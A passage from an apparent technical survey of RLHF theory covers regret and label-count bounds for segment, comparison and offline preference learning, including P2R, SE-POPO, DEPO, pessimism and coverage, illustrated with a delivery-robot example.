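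|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 billion | 72 billion | about $10^{20}$ | about $10^{20}$ |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 39 | 380 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 82 | 1,600 |
| 25 | 2 | 2.7 | 14 | 71 | 1,800 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.6 | 12 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 13 | 135 | 13,500 |

Labelling every step takes nearly twice as many episodes as labelling every fourth step, and more than seven times as many labels. The best value of $m$ is somewhat lower here than the formula suggests, because $e^{Hr_{\max}/m}$ underestimates the inverse slope when returns are small. With the exact slope, the best number of segments is about 32, each with a largest return of about 1.5.

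The answer changes again if the number of labels is fixed. With a budget of $N = mK$ labels, finer segments leave fewer episodes, so total regret is no longer a fair comparison. The lower bound on the average regret per episode is proportional to

$$\frac{m\,e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}}{\sqrt N},$$

which is smallest at $m = Hr_{\max}/2$, where the largest return of a segment is 2. In the example that means 25 segments, and the direct calculation favours about 20. Which budget matters depends on the labeller's work. If most of the effort goes into watching, the number of episodes is the better measure of cost. If each judgement takes thought, it is the number of labels.

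This argument has limits. The theorem requires $r_{\max} \ge \tfrac12$, so the turning point $Hr_{\max}$ is never below $H/2$. Once $r_{\max}$ reaches 1, the turning point is at least $H$, and the formula favours single-step segments. This is the case for the delivery robot, whose handover alone is worth 5. The lower bound of Du and colleagues also contains $\sqrt m$ and doesn't restrict $r_{\max}$, so the turning point can come earlier under that bound.

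The upper bounds have no such minimum in this example. They include $\nu(K)$, which grows roughly with the square of the segment length when segments are long, and this growth outweighs the factor $\sqrt m$. The proofs therefore do not show whether regret rises again for very short segments.

The experiments don't settle the question either. In the task of Du and colleagues, the formula predicts nearly equal regret for 20 to 100 segments, so a small rise at the end would be hard to see. The main experiments of Liu and colleagues should be more revealing, because they use $H = 24$ and $r_{\max} = 0.1$. With these values, the formula puts the turning point at two or three segments and predicts twice as much regret for 24 segments as for two, but Liu and colleagues report that regret fell substantially as $m$ increased.

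This doesn't contradict their theorem, which excludes such small rewards, but it is surprising given how little a single-step label reveals in this task. The best policy returns 2.4 and the worst returns 0. With one label per episode, their approval rates are 92 and 50 per cent, and about eight episodes of each are enough to tell them apart. With 24 labels per episode, the rates are 52.5 and 50 per cent, and telling them apart takes about 133 episodes of each.

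The algorithm is probably the cause. When segments are long, it adds a lot of noise to its estimates because labels could be badly saturated, even though the largest possible return in this task is only 2.4. A less conservative algorithm might do best with a few long segments, but neither paper tests one.

### Segments of unequal length

A learner doesn't have to cut every episode into equal parts. Liu and colleagues also study an algorithm that observes the whole trajectory, then chooses how many segments to cut it into and where, and only then receives the labels. It weights each label according to the flattest slope that a segment of that length could have.

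The regret bound for this algorithm depends on the segment lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$ mainly through the square root of

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{1}{\sigma'(\ell_i r_{\max})} = \sum_{i=1}^m\big(e^{\ell_i r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell_i r_{\max}}\big).$$

The inverse slope is a convex function of segment length, so for a fixed number of segments, the sum of their inverse slopes is smallest when all lengths are equal. One long segment can account for most of the sum. With $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, four segments of 25 steps give a sum of about 1.1 million, while segments of 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps give about 490 million. The regret bound contains the square root of this sum, so the unequal lengths make that factor about 21 times larger.

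For a fixed number of segments, equal lengths therefore minimise the dominant term in an upper bound on the regret of one algorithm. Liu and colleagues do not give a lower bound for segments of variable length, and they leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal lengths.

The bound uses only the length of a segment and assumes that every step in it might earn $r_{\max}$. For the robot's lawn route, judged as a whole, the bound must cover a return of 20, where the inverse slope is about 490 million. The actual return is 1, where the inverse slope is about 5. A learner with a rough idea of the rewards could place its cuts so that gains and losses within a segment offset each other, which would keep the returns of even long segments on the steep part of the sigmoid.

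The experiments don't test this idea, because Liu and colleagues used the same cuts in every episode instead of letting the learner adapt them to what had happened. They compared equal cuts with increasingly unequal ones, for four and six segments, and equal cuts had the lowest regret.

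## Are comparisons harder to learn from than numerical rewards?

Anyone who knows the returns of two trajectories can simulate a comparison label, so comparisons can't contain more information than exact returns. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, found that, despite the missing information, comparisons need not require more episodes than numerical rewards do. The number of labels needed, however, depends on which two trajectories the person compares.

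### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues place an interface called P2R, short for "preference-to-reward", between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that expects numbers. It works as follows:

1. P2R runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory $\tau_0$ as a fixed reference.
2. When the algorithm needs the return of a trajectory $\tau$, P2R checks the reward functions that still fit the labels. If they nearly agree on $G(\tau) - G(\tau_0)$, it passes on that difference without asking anyone.
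3. If they disagree, people compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. P2R converts the share of wins into a difference in return by inverting the link function, passes it on, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm receives each return minus $G(\tau_0)$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. These values also contain small errors, so the algorithm has to tolerate errors up to some size $g$. This is a mild requirement for small tabular problems, where any algorithm tolerates errors of order $\varepsilon/H$ with no additional data.

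By Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues, the learner then finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in as many episodes as the algorithm would need with true rewards. If the reward is linear in $d$ features, the number of labels is of order

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{g^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is again the largest inverse slope of the link function. This number doesn't grow with the number of episodes, because P2R stops asking once the labels have settled the reward. Labelling every episode would be far more work if the algorithm needs millions of them. Learning the whole reward in advance would require exploring the environment first, which can be as hard as the original task.

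However, the factor $\kappa^2$ can be very large. If people compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, $\kappa^2$ is about 26. If they compare whole episodes, it is about 3,200 for four steps and $2\times10^{17}$ for 20 steps. The claim that comparisons add little or no difficulty therefore holds for the number of episodes needed, but it holds for the number of labels only when the returns stay close together.

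P2R picks its reference trajectory $\tau_0$ at random and never replaces it, so the number of comparisons it needs depends on that choice. Suppose it has to estimate the return of the delivery robot's pavement route, which is 5, with a standard error of 0.5. This takes about 600 comparisons if $\tau_0$ waits at the depot, and about 32,000 if $\tau_0$ crosses the lawn and never hands over the parcel, for a return of −4. It would take only 16 if $\tau_0$ also had a return of 5.

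Wang and colleagues also prove that the learner must know the link function. Suppose three outcomes A, B and C are worth 1, $b$ and 0, and people prefer A to B 59.9 per cent of the time, B to C 64.6 per cent and A to C 73.1 per cent. If the link function is the sigmoid, $b$ is 0.6. Another increasing link function gives the same three percentages with $b = 0.8$, so more labels on these outcomes would not show which value is right. An agent that can take B or accept a 70 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise, should gamble if $b$ is 0.6 and take B if $b$ is 0.8.

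### When no reward explains the preferences

P2R assumes that the labels are generated by an underlying reward. Suppose customers prefer delivery style A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two to one. No reward can produce this cycle, because A would have to be worth more than itself. With A as the fixed reference, P2R would rank C highest, even though customers prefer B to C.

Wang and colleagues then aim for the *von Neumann winner*, a policy, possibly random, that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy. In the example, the robot would pick each style a third of the time. Such a policy always exists. When a reward does explain the labels and the transitions are deterministic, it is the policy with the highest return, but with random transitions it may not be. In an earlier example, one policy earned 5 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, while the other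 always earned 0.4. If these are the only two policies, the von Neumann winner is the second, even though its expected return is lower.

Wang and colleagues find the winner by setting up a game between two players, each acting in a separate copy of the environment. The comparison label determines which player gets the point. If preferences depend only on the final state, each player can run an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards change from episode to episode. With regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, the players come within $\varepsilon$ of the winner after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an optimistic algorithm, which plans with the most favourable model that fits the data.

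The first of these guarantees has no factor $\kappa$ because the game is defined in terms of win rates, so the learner never has to convert a win rate into a return.

### Fewer labels for the same regret

P2R's guarantee covers the final policy, not the losses during learning. Wu and Sun (2023) address those losses in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* with an algorithm called PR-LSVI. It assumes a linear Markov decision process, as Liu and colleagues do in their work on segments. It uses Thompson sampling, adding random noise to both the reward and the estimates of future value.

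The opponent in each comparison is the policy from the previous round. Every policy runs twice, once as the new policy and once as the opponent, so the total regret is about twice that of the new policies alone. Wu and Sun point out that using the previous policy as the opponent avoids the uninformative labels that come from running a nearly deterministic policy against itself. The proof also requires an opponent that doesn't depend on the current round's noise.

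PR-LSVI doesn't request a label in every round. It draws pairs of rewards at random from its current uncertainty and calculates how much they disagree, on average, about the difference between the two returns. It asks a person only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithms, Theorem 4.2 bounds the regret by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt d\,K + d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt{(\kappa + B^2)K},$$

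plus a term that doesn't grow with $K$, and the number of labels by $d^4(\kappa+B^2)^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $B$ caps the length of the reward vector.

If the threshold is $K^{-a}$ for some $a$ between 0 and ½, regret grows as $K^{1-a}$ and the number of labels as $K^{2a}$. Ignoring constants, a million rounds with $a = ½$ result in a regret of 1,000 and require a million labels. With $a = ¼$, the regret is about 32,000, but 1,000 labels are enough. In both cases, the number of labels is one over the square of the average loss per round. A lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 for single-step comparisons shows that no algorithm can improve on these powers of $K$.

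PR-LSVI runs in polynomial time with the Bradley-Terry model. Wu and Sun describe it as the first algorithm for learning from comparisons that has both polynomial running time and sublinear worst-case regret, even in small tabular problems. They also give a Thompson sampling algorithm for nonlinear models, which achieves the same trade-off on average over a known prior.

The bounds for both algorithms still contain $\kappa$, although successive policies may well be close in quality. The proofs use the flattest slope that any two trajectories could produce, so the bounds don't improve when the policies being compared are close. As with P2R, the bound on the number of labels contains $\kappa^2$.

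### Why a weak opponent makes labels uninformative

The same problem occurs in training language models, where a policy generates a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and a person compares two responses to the same prompt. This is a single-step decision problem. Let $R_{\max}$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards of a response.

Many such methods build on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. If a policy maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, the reward for a response equals the penalty weight times the logarithm of the response's probability under this policy divided by its probability under the reference, plus a constant for the prompt. A policy's probabilities therefore predict the comparisons, and DPO adjusts them to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible.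 *Exploratory preference optimisation* (XPO), which Xie, Foster and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a bonus that favours optimistic estimates, so the policy samples responses whose reward is uncertain.

XPO's bound on the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, every earlier bound for this setting under the Bradley-Terry model grew this way, and Xie and colleagues thought it might be unavoidable. Chen and colleagues trace the exponential factor to the same inverse slope that appears as $\kappa$ in the bounds for whole episodes. Here the inverse slope depends on $r(y) - r(y')$, the gap in reward between the response $y$ and its opponent $y'$.

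Many algorithms draw $y'$ from the initial model. As the policy improves, its responses beat $y'$ almost every time, even when they are far from the best.

The next table shows the effect for two options with returns of 50 and 49.5. Both options face the same opponent, and the last column gives how many comparisons each option needs for the difference in win rates to reach twice its standard error.

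| Opponent's return | Win rate of 50 | Win rate of 49.5 | Comparisons per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 | 62.2% | 50.0% | 130 |
| 48 | 88.1% | 81.8% | 250 |
| 45 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 3,800 |
| 40 | 99.995% | 99.993% | 550,000 |
| 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% | about $10^{23}$ |

An opponent two units behind is almost as useful as a perfect match. Beyond that, each additional unit multiplies the cost by almost $e$.

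### SE-POPO: replacing the opponent

Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor with an algorithm called SE-POPO. Its inner loop, POPO, keeps the opponent fixed and minimises regret in win probability instead of reward:

$$\text{Reg}_{\text{pref}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K \mathbb E\big[P(y^* \text{ beats } y') - P(y_k \text{ beats } y')\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the best response, $y_k$ is the policy's response in round $k$, and $y'$ comes from the opponent. POPO is DPO with a different bonus, which favours policies with a high estimated win rate against the opponent. XPO's bonus concerns the reward itself. If the penalty for leaving the reference policy is small enough, POPO's preference regret is of order $\sqrt{dK\log M}$, up to further logarithms, where $M$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $R_{\max}$ does not appear.

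A policy can have low preference regret and still earn far less reward than the best policy. Suppose the best response is worth 50 and the opponent's is worth 0. A policy whose responses are worth 10 wins 99.995 per cent of its comparisons, so its preference regret is 0.00005 per round, but it earns 40 less reward per round than the best policy.

Lemma 4.1 of Chen and colleagues rules this out if the policy's response is at most 1 better than the opponent's. In that case,

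$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20R_{\max}\big[P(y^* \text{ beats } y') - P(y \text{ beats } y')\big].$$

The proof has three cases. In the first, $y^*$ beats $y'$ more than 80 per cent of the time. A response that is at most 1 better than $y'$ beats it at most 73 per cent of the time, so the win rates of $y^*$ and $y$ differ by more than 0.05. The right-hand side is then at least $R_{\max}$, which is the most any response can fall short. In the second case, $y$ beats $y'$ less than 45 per cent of the time. The win rates again differ by at least 0.05, because $y^*$ wins at least half the time. In the remaining case, the rewards of $y^*$ and $y$ are both within 1.5 of the reward of $y'$. The slope of the sigmoid is at least 0.149 in that range, so the difference in win rate is at least 0.149 times the difference in reward.

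The learner therefore needs an opponent close to the best response, which it doesn't have at the start. SE-POPO runs POPO repeatedly, using the policy from each run as the opponent in the next. If the opponent's response has reward 0 and the best response has reward 50, a policy with preference regret below 0.25 per round wins at least 75 per cent of the time. If that policy's responses are all equally good, their reward must be at least 1.1 higher than the opponent's. Each run needs to raise the reward by only about one unit, so about $R_{\max}$ runs are enough.

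On some prompts a run fails to gain its unit. With $T$ rounds per run, the share of such prompts is of order $R_{\max}\sqrt{d\log M/T}$. These shares add up over $R_{\max}$ runs, and each failure can cost up to $R_{\max}$ in reward, so the final shortfall is of order $R_{\max}^3\sqrt{d\log M/T}$. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes about $R_{\max}^6\,d\log M/\varepsilon^2$ rounds per run. The total in Theorem 4.5 is therefore of order

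$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log M}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $R_{\max} = 50$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is about $8\times10^{11}$, far smaller than $e^{R_{\max}}$, which is about $5\times10^{21}$. For $R_{\max} = 10$, $R_{\max}^7$ is larger, at ten million compared with about 22,000. Chen and colleagues call their guarantee strictly better than the earlier ones, but its factor is smaller than $e^{R_{\max}}$ only when $R_{\max}$ exceeds about 21. For an earlier factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, the threshold would be about 7.

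The theorem also assumes that the win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses. A sigmoid of a linear reward is not linear in the reward's features, so $d$ can be much larger than the number of reward parameters. An appendix replaces the assumption with a more general measure of complexity.

### Why approval labels have no such escape

SE-POPO avoids an exponential factor that Du and colleagues proved no learner can avoid with approval labels. The two results are consistent because an approval label is a comparison with an imaginary segment that returns 0, so learning from approvals always corresponds to the last row of the table, however good the behaviour becomes. A learner would need about $10^{23}$ approval labels for each of two segments to tell a return of 50 from one of 49.5. A person who compares the two directly prefers the better one 62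 per cent of the time, and about 60 such labels are enough.

In the hard problem of Du and colleagues, where the returns are 50 and 45, a direct comparison favours the higher return 99.3 per cent of the time. The advantage arises because the learner can choose what to compare against. A learner that always compares with waiting at the depot loses it, since waiting also returns 0.

If the person raised their threshold for approval as the robot improved, approvals would be informative again, but the learner would have to know the threshold at each point. Asking the person to compare each delivery with the last one would avoid this problem by replacing approvals with comparisons.

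The proof for SE-POPO covers only single decisions, in which the policy gives one response to one prompt. Chen and colleagues leave conversations with several turns to future work. Multi-step environments add another difficulty when transitions are random. Two policies with the same expected return can then produce trajectories whose returns differ by 50, so choosing policies with similar expected returns doesn't always give trajectories with similar returns to compare. A learner could look for close pairs among the trajectories it has already collected, but the theorem doesn't cover that either. The guarantees for multi-step comparisons, from *Dueling RL* to Wu and Sun, still include $\kappa$.

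### The language-model experiments

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using comparison labels from another language model. The table shows the results after the third round. The labelling model also judged the results in the first two columns, while other judges scored AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

| | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | MT-Bench | Average length |
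|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO scores highest on every quality measure, but mostly by a small amount, and Chen and colleagues report no error margins. In a later experiment with nearly the same set-up, described below, POPO reached 73.2 per cent on held-out prompts and XPO 72.9, each with an error margin of more than half a point. SE-POPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is larger, but Chen and colleagues tuned the strength of the exploration bonus on AlpacaEval for both XPO and SE-POPO. On nine academic tests, SE-POPO was best in four, DPO in three and XPO in two.

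The experiment also tests a simplified algorithm. Both responses come from the current policy, which changes after each of the three rounds, and the code omits part of the bonus that was too slow to compute. The rewards may also not have been far enough apart for the exponential factor to matter. If every prompt had the same reward gap, a win rate of 91 per cent would mean a gap of 2.3, where the sigmoid still has a third of its maximum slope.

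A separate test used DPO without any bonus to isolate the effect of the opponent, the model that supplies the second response. When both responses came from the current policy, the win rate over the initial model rose from 87.0 per cent in the second round to 91.2 per cent in the third. When the second response came from the initial model, the win rate rose from 86.8 to 89.4 per cent. This agrees with the theory, though the gap is small. The published average rewards for the third round instead favour the initial model as opponent, with −0.02 against −2.63 for the current policy. These two numbers are probably swapped, because the main results give −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the current policy.

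### No exploration bonus at all

All the algorithms so far explore deliberately, through bonuses or random noise. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that a learner can do without either if its goal includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E\Big[R(x,y) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)\Big],$$

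where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. In each round the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from $\pi_0$, gets a comparison, refits the reward and adopts the policy that is optimal for the new estimate.

This works because the best policy for any reward $R$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta R(y)}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, this policy produces every response at least $e^{-\eta}$ times as often as the reference policy, so a few unlucky labels can never make the learner stop producing a response entirely.

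Wu and colleagues prove regret of order $\log K$, measured against the policy that maximises $J$. They also prove logarithmic regret for preferences that no reward can represent. The target is then the equilibrium of a penalised game, and the bound is of order $e^\eta d\log(MK)$, where $M$ now counts candidate preference models. The penalty makes the best policy change gradually with the reward, so an error of size $\delta$ in the estimated reward adds only about $\delta^2$ to the regret. Squared errors shrink as $1/k$, so they sum to about $\log K$.

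This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order $\sqrt K$ for ordinary regret, because the target here is the best policy under the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives a response worth 1 and a response worth 0 equally often. With $\eta = 5$, the best penalised policy gives the better response 99.3 per cent of the time. Measured by reward alone, it loses 0.0067 in every round, or 6,700 over a million rounds. If the reference policy gives the better response only once in a million, the best penalised policy still gives it only about 15 times in 100,000. The learner can skip exploration partly because the target doesn't require it to use rare good responses. Weakening the penalty makes the best penalised policy use them more often, but it also increases $e^\eta$.

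The comparisons here are against a fixed reference policy, which Chen and colleagues warn against. This does no harm under the Bradley-Terry model because Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps the slope of the logistic function from falling below about 0.197. The theorem therefore doesn't cover large reward ranges.

### Directing exploration to what the data lack

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the uncertainty measure $u_k$ from the algorithms for whole episodes. Their algorithm, DEPO, describes each pair of responses by features from the language model's internal activations. It gives a larger bonus to pairs unlike those already compared.

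The theory assumes that rewards are linear in $d$ known features, that the reward vector has length at most $S$ and that the feature vector of a pair has length at most 1. It also uses a diversity number $\gamma$. In every direction of feature space, the squared component of a new pair must be at least $\gamma$ on average. The preference regret is then of order

$$\sqrt K\log M + e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac K\gamma} + \frac1{\gamma^2}\right),$$

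up to logarithms. Without the diversity condition, the second term becomes $e^{O(S)}d\sqrt K$.

Under Zhang and colleagues' own assumptions, the first bound can't be tighter than the worst case, at least up to constants and logarithms, although they say it adapts to the task and can be. Across $d$ perpendicular directions, the squared components of a vector of length at most 1 add up to at most 1, so $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The factor $\sqrt{d/\gamma}$ is therefore at least the worst-case factor, $d$. The bound also brings back an exponential dependence on the reward scale, through $S$. It covers only preference regret, and it doesn't rule out an opponent so weak that a large loss of reward doesn't show up in that regret.

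The experiments are more favourable. With the same base model and labelling model as Chen and colleagues, DEPO had a win rate of 74.1 per cent on held-out prompts and 41.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 73.2 and 40.1 per cent for POPO. Zhang and colleagues also varied the opponent, and again using the current policy worked slightly better than using the initial model (92.5 against 91.7 per cent). This may not be independent evidence, because the average rewards for the weaker opponent, −4.09 and −2.63, match two values in Chen and colleagues' table to two decimal places, although the algorithms differ.

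In an experiment on programming problems, the program that passed more test cases was labelled as the preferred one. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter coding model, DEPO solved 62.5 per cent of the easy problems, 18.8 per cent of the medium ones and 9.7 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 58.2, 15.0 and 9.2 per cent for POPO. These labels contain no human error, so they don't follow the Bradley-Terry model on which the regret bound depends. They also discard information, since the number of tests passed is already a numerical reward that the learner could have used directly.

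## When does a reward model that fits the labels lead to a good policy?

In the last three sections, the learner chose what to try next and received a label on it. If its reward model overrated a route, the learner would soon take that route and the labels would correct the mistake. Many projects instead start from a fixed set of labels collected earlier. In this *offline* setting, nothing corrects an overrated route before the robot is deployed.

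Suppose the delivery robot can choose between the pavement, with a return of 5, the lawn, with a return of 1, and a narrow alley where it gets stuck, with a return of 0. In 1,000 comparisons, people compare the lawn with the pavement 999 times and with the alley once. They prefer the pavement in 981 of the 999 cases. In the single comparison with the alley, the person has a 27 per cent chance of picking the alley by mistake.

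If that happens, maximum likelihood sets the alley's return as high as the model allows, because no other label contradicts it. The fitted model then predicts 982 of the 1,000 labels correctly, one more than the true reward does. A robot that plans with this model drives into the alley and loses 5 in every episode. Another million comparisons between the pavement and the lawn would not help, because they would give no information about the alley.

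The risk grows with the number of rarely labelled options. With 20 alleys like this one and a single comparison for each, the chance that at least one wins its comparison is 99.8 per cent. The robot looks for the highest estimate, so it will almost certainly find an alley that won its comparison by chance.

### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* describes how well the labelled data include what a policy would do. For comparisons, let $x_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in the $i$-th label, let $\phi(\pi)$ be the expected features of policy $\pi$, and let $v$ be the features of some reference behaviour. With $n$ labels, the coverage coefficient is

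$$C(\pi) = \sqrt{(\phi(\pi)-v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(\pi)-v)},\qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

A large coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient is infinite if the data contain no information about the difference between $\pi$ and the reference. Dividing it by $\sqrt n$ gives the uncertainty $u_k$ that the online algorithms used, apart from their penalty term.

In the example, with the lawn route as the reference, the coefficient is 1.0 for the pavement and 31.6 for the alley. A reference is needed because comparisons only reveal differences in return. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) recommends using a feature vector that is common in the data as the reference. A poor choice of reference can make the coefficient infinite even when the data are enough to determine which option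 is better.

### Pessimism

An offline learner should choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across all plausible rewards. This principle is called *pessimism*, and it is the opposite of online learners' optimism about uncertain options.

In the example, we can call a reward plausible if its log-likelihood is within 3 of the best fit's. Even if the alley won its only comparison, under some plausible rewards it is 2.9 below the lawn. The pavement is at least 3.5 above the lawn under every plausible reward, so the pessimistic robot takes the pavement.

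Zhu and colleagues' version uses the ellipsoid of plausible rewards from the online algorithms. Each policy's score is its estimated advantage over the reference minus $f\,C(\pi)$, where

$$f \approx \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

and $\kappa$ is again the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid. If the true reward is in the ellipsoid, no policy's score exceeds its true advantage. The best policy $\pi^*$ scores at most $2f\,C(\pi^*)$ below its true advantage. The chosen policy has a score at least as high, so it loses at most $2f\,C(\pi^*)$.

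This bound requires good coverage only of the best policy. A greedy learner, which picks the policy with the highest estimate, can lose up to $f\,[C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi)]$, where $\hat\pi$ is that policy. $C(\hat\pi)$ can be large because overrated options tend to be the ones with few labels.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference can persist at every sample size. They construct a problem with four actions in which the greedy policy's expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability. They also simulated this problem with 10 to 500 labels, repeating each size 100 times. The maximum-likelihood estimate converged when they weighted its errors by how often the data covered them, but the greedy policy didn't improve.

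They also prove that no method can beat the rate $C(\pi^*)\sqrt{d/n}$ in general. Pessimism achieves this rate up to a constant that includes $\kappa$, so saturation remains a problem.

### Rewards that are not linear

The ellipsoid needs a reward that is linear in known features. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with the likelihood rule from the alley example. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works as follows:

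1. It finds the reward $\hat r$ under which the labels are most probable.
2. It keeps the set $\mathcal R$ of all candidate rewards whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of that maximum.
3. It returns the policy that maximises $\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(J(\pi;r) - \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\big)$, where $J(\pi;r)$ is the policy's expected return under $r$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a known distribution of reference trajectories.

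Coverage also needs a more general definition. For a candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)$ be its error in predicting the difference in return between two trajectories. Zhan and colleagues define

$$C_r(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau_0\sim\pi,\ \tau_1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau_0\sim\mu_0,\ \tau_1\sim\mu_1}[\Delta_r^2]}}\right\},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions that the two labelled trajectories come from. The coefficient is the largest error a candidate can make on the target policy for each unit of error it makes on the data. If a candidate can be wrong about the policy and right about all the data, the coefficient is infinite.

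FREEHAND comes within $\varepsilon$ of any target policy $\pi$ with a number of labels of order

$$\frac{\kappa^2\,C_r(\pi)^2\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of candidate rewards. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ is about $d$.

The target need not be the best policy. If it is the reference itself, the coefficient is zero, so with high probability FREEHAND's policy is no worse than the behaviour in the data. A greedy learner has no such guarantee, as the alley example shows. FREEHAND's drawback is that step 3 is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint $r\in\mathcal R$ with a penalty term in practice.

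### Must the data contain whole trajectories?

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions 20 times in a row, and the best policy always takes the first action. The policy that produced the data took each action with probability 1/2. Both actions are common in the data at every step, but the best sequence occurs on average only once in $2^{20}$, or about a million, trajectories.

Whether these data are good enough depends on the reward. If the return is a sum of 20 separate contributions, $C_r^2$ is 10, because labels on other sequences also give information about what each action contributes. If the return can be any function of the whole sequence, $C_r^2$ is about 520,000, because almost the only way to learn about the best sequence is to see it in the data.

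The distinction corresponds to two common measures of coverage. *Step coverage* is the largest ratio between how often the target policy and the data policy $\mu$ visit a state-action pair at a given step,

$$C_{sa}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

where $d_h$ is the probability of the pair at step $h$. *Trajectory coverage* is the same ratio for whole trajectories. They are 2 and about a million in this example.

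Zhan and colleagues prove that step coverage isn't enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, even when the reward is a sum over steps. For any bound $C > 1$ on the step ratio, there are problems where the expected shortfall stays at least of order $\min\{C-1, 1\}$, no matter how large the data set is.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that step coverage alone is enough to guarantee a good policy from trajectory comparisons when rewards add up over steps (Theorem 3). This looks like the opposite of the previous result.

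The theorems make different assumptions about the data. Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in a pair are drawn independently from one policy that depends only on the current state. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories, including those in which actions at different steps depend on one another.

For example, suppose the delivery robot first takes the pavement or the lawn, then at the door hands the parcel over or tosses it. Half the trajectories in the data combine the pavement with a toss, and the other half combine the lawn with a handover. Each choice appears half the time, so step coverage is 2. If people are indifferent between the two combinations, the pavement and the handover may each be worth 4 more than the alternative, or each 4 less. The best combination is then either the pavement with a handover or the lawn with a toss, and no number of labels on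 these data can show which.

A data policy that depends only on the current state can't produce this pattern. Its choice at the door between handing over and tossing doesn't depend on the route, so all four combinations occur. More generally, whenever two of its trajectories pass through the same state, the data also contain the beginning of one followed by the end of the other. A reward that predicts all these returns correctly can differ from the true reward on individual steps only by potential shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

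### The price of one label per trajectory

Ren and Xie first consider a numerical label whose average is the trajectory's return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the label between 0 and $H$. In each round, their algorithm, OPAC, finds a reward and a value function that fit the labels and the transitions while giving the current policy the lowest possible estimated value relative to the data. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. OPAC outputs a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

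If the candidate rewards and value functions are rich enough, the shortfall after enough rounds is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

up to logarithms, so about $H^4C_{sa}(\pi^*)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough. A lower bound of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ shows that the dependence on $H$ and $\varepsilon$ can't be improved. Ren and Xie compare this with a known lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for learners that see a reward after every step. The difference is one factor of $H$, or 100 for episodes of 100 steps.

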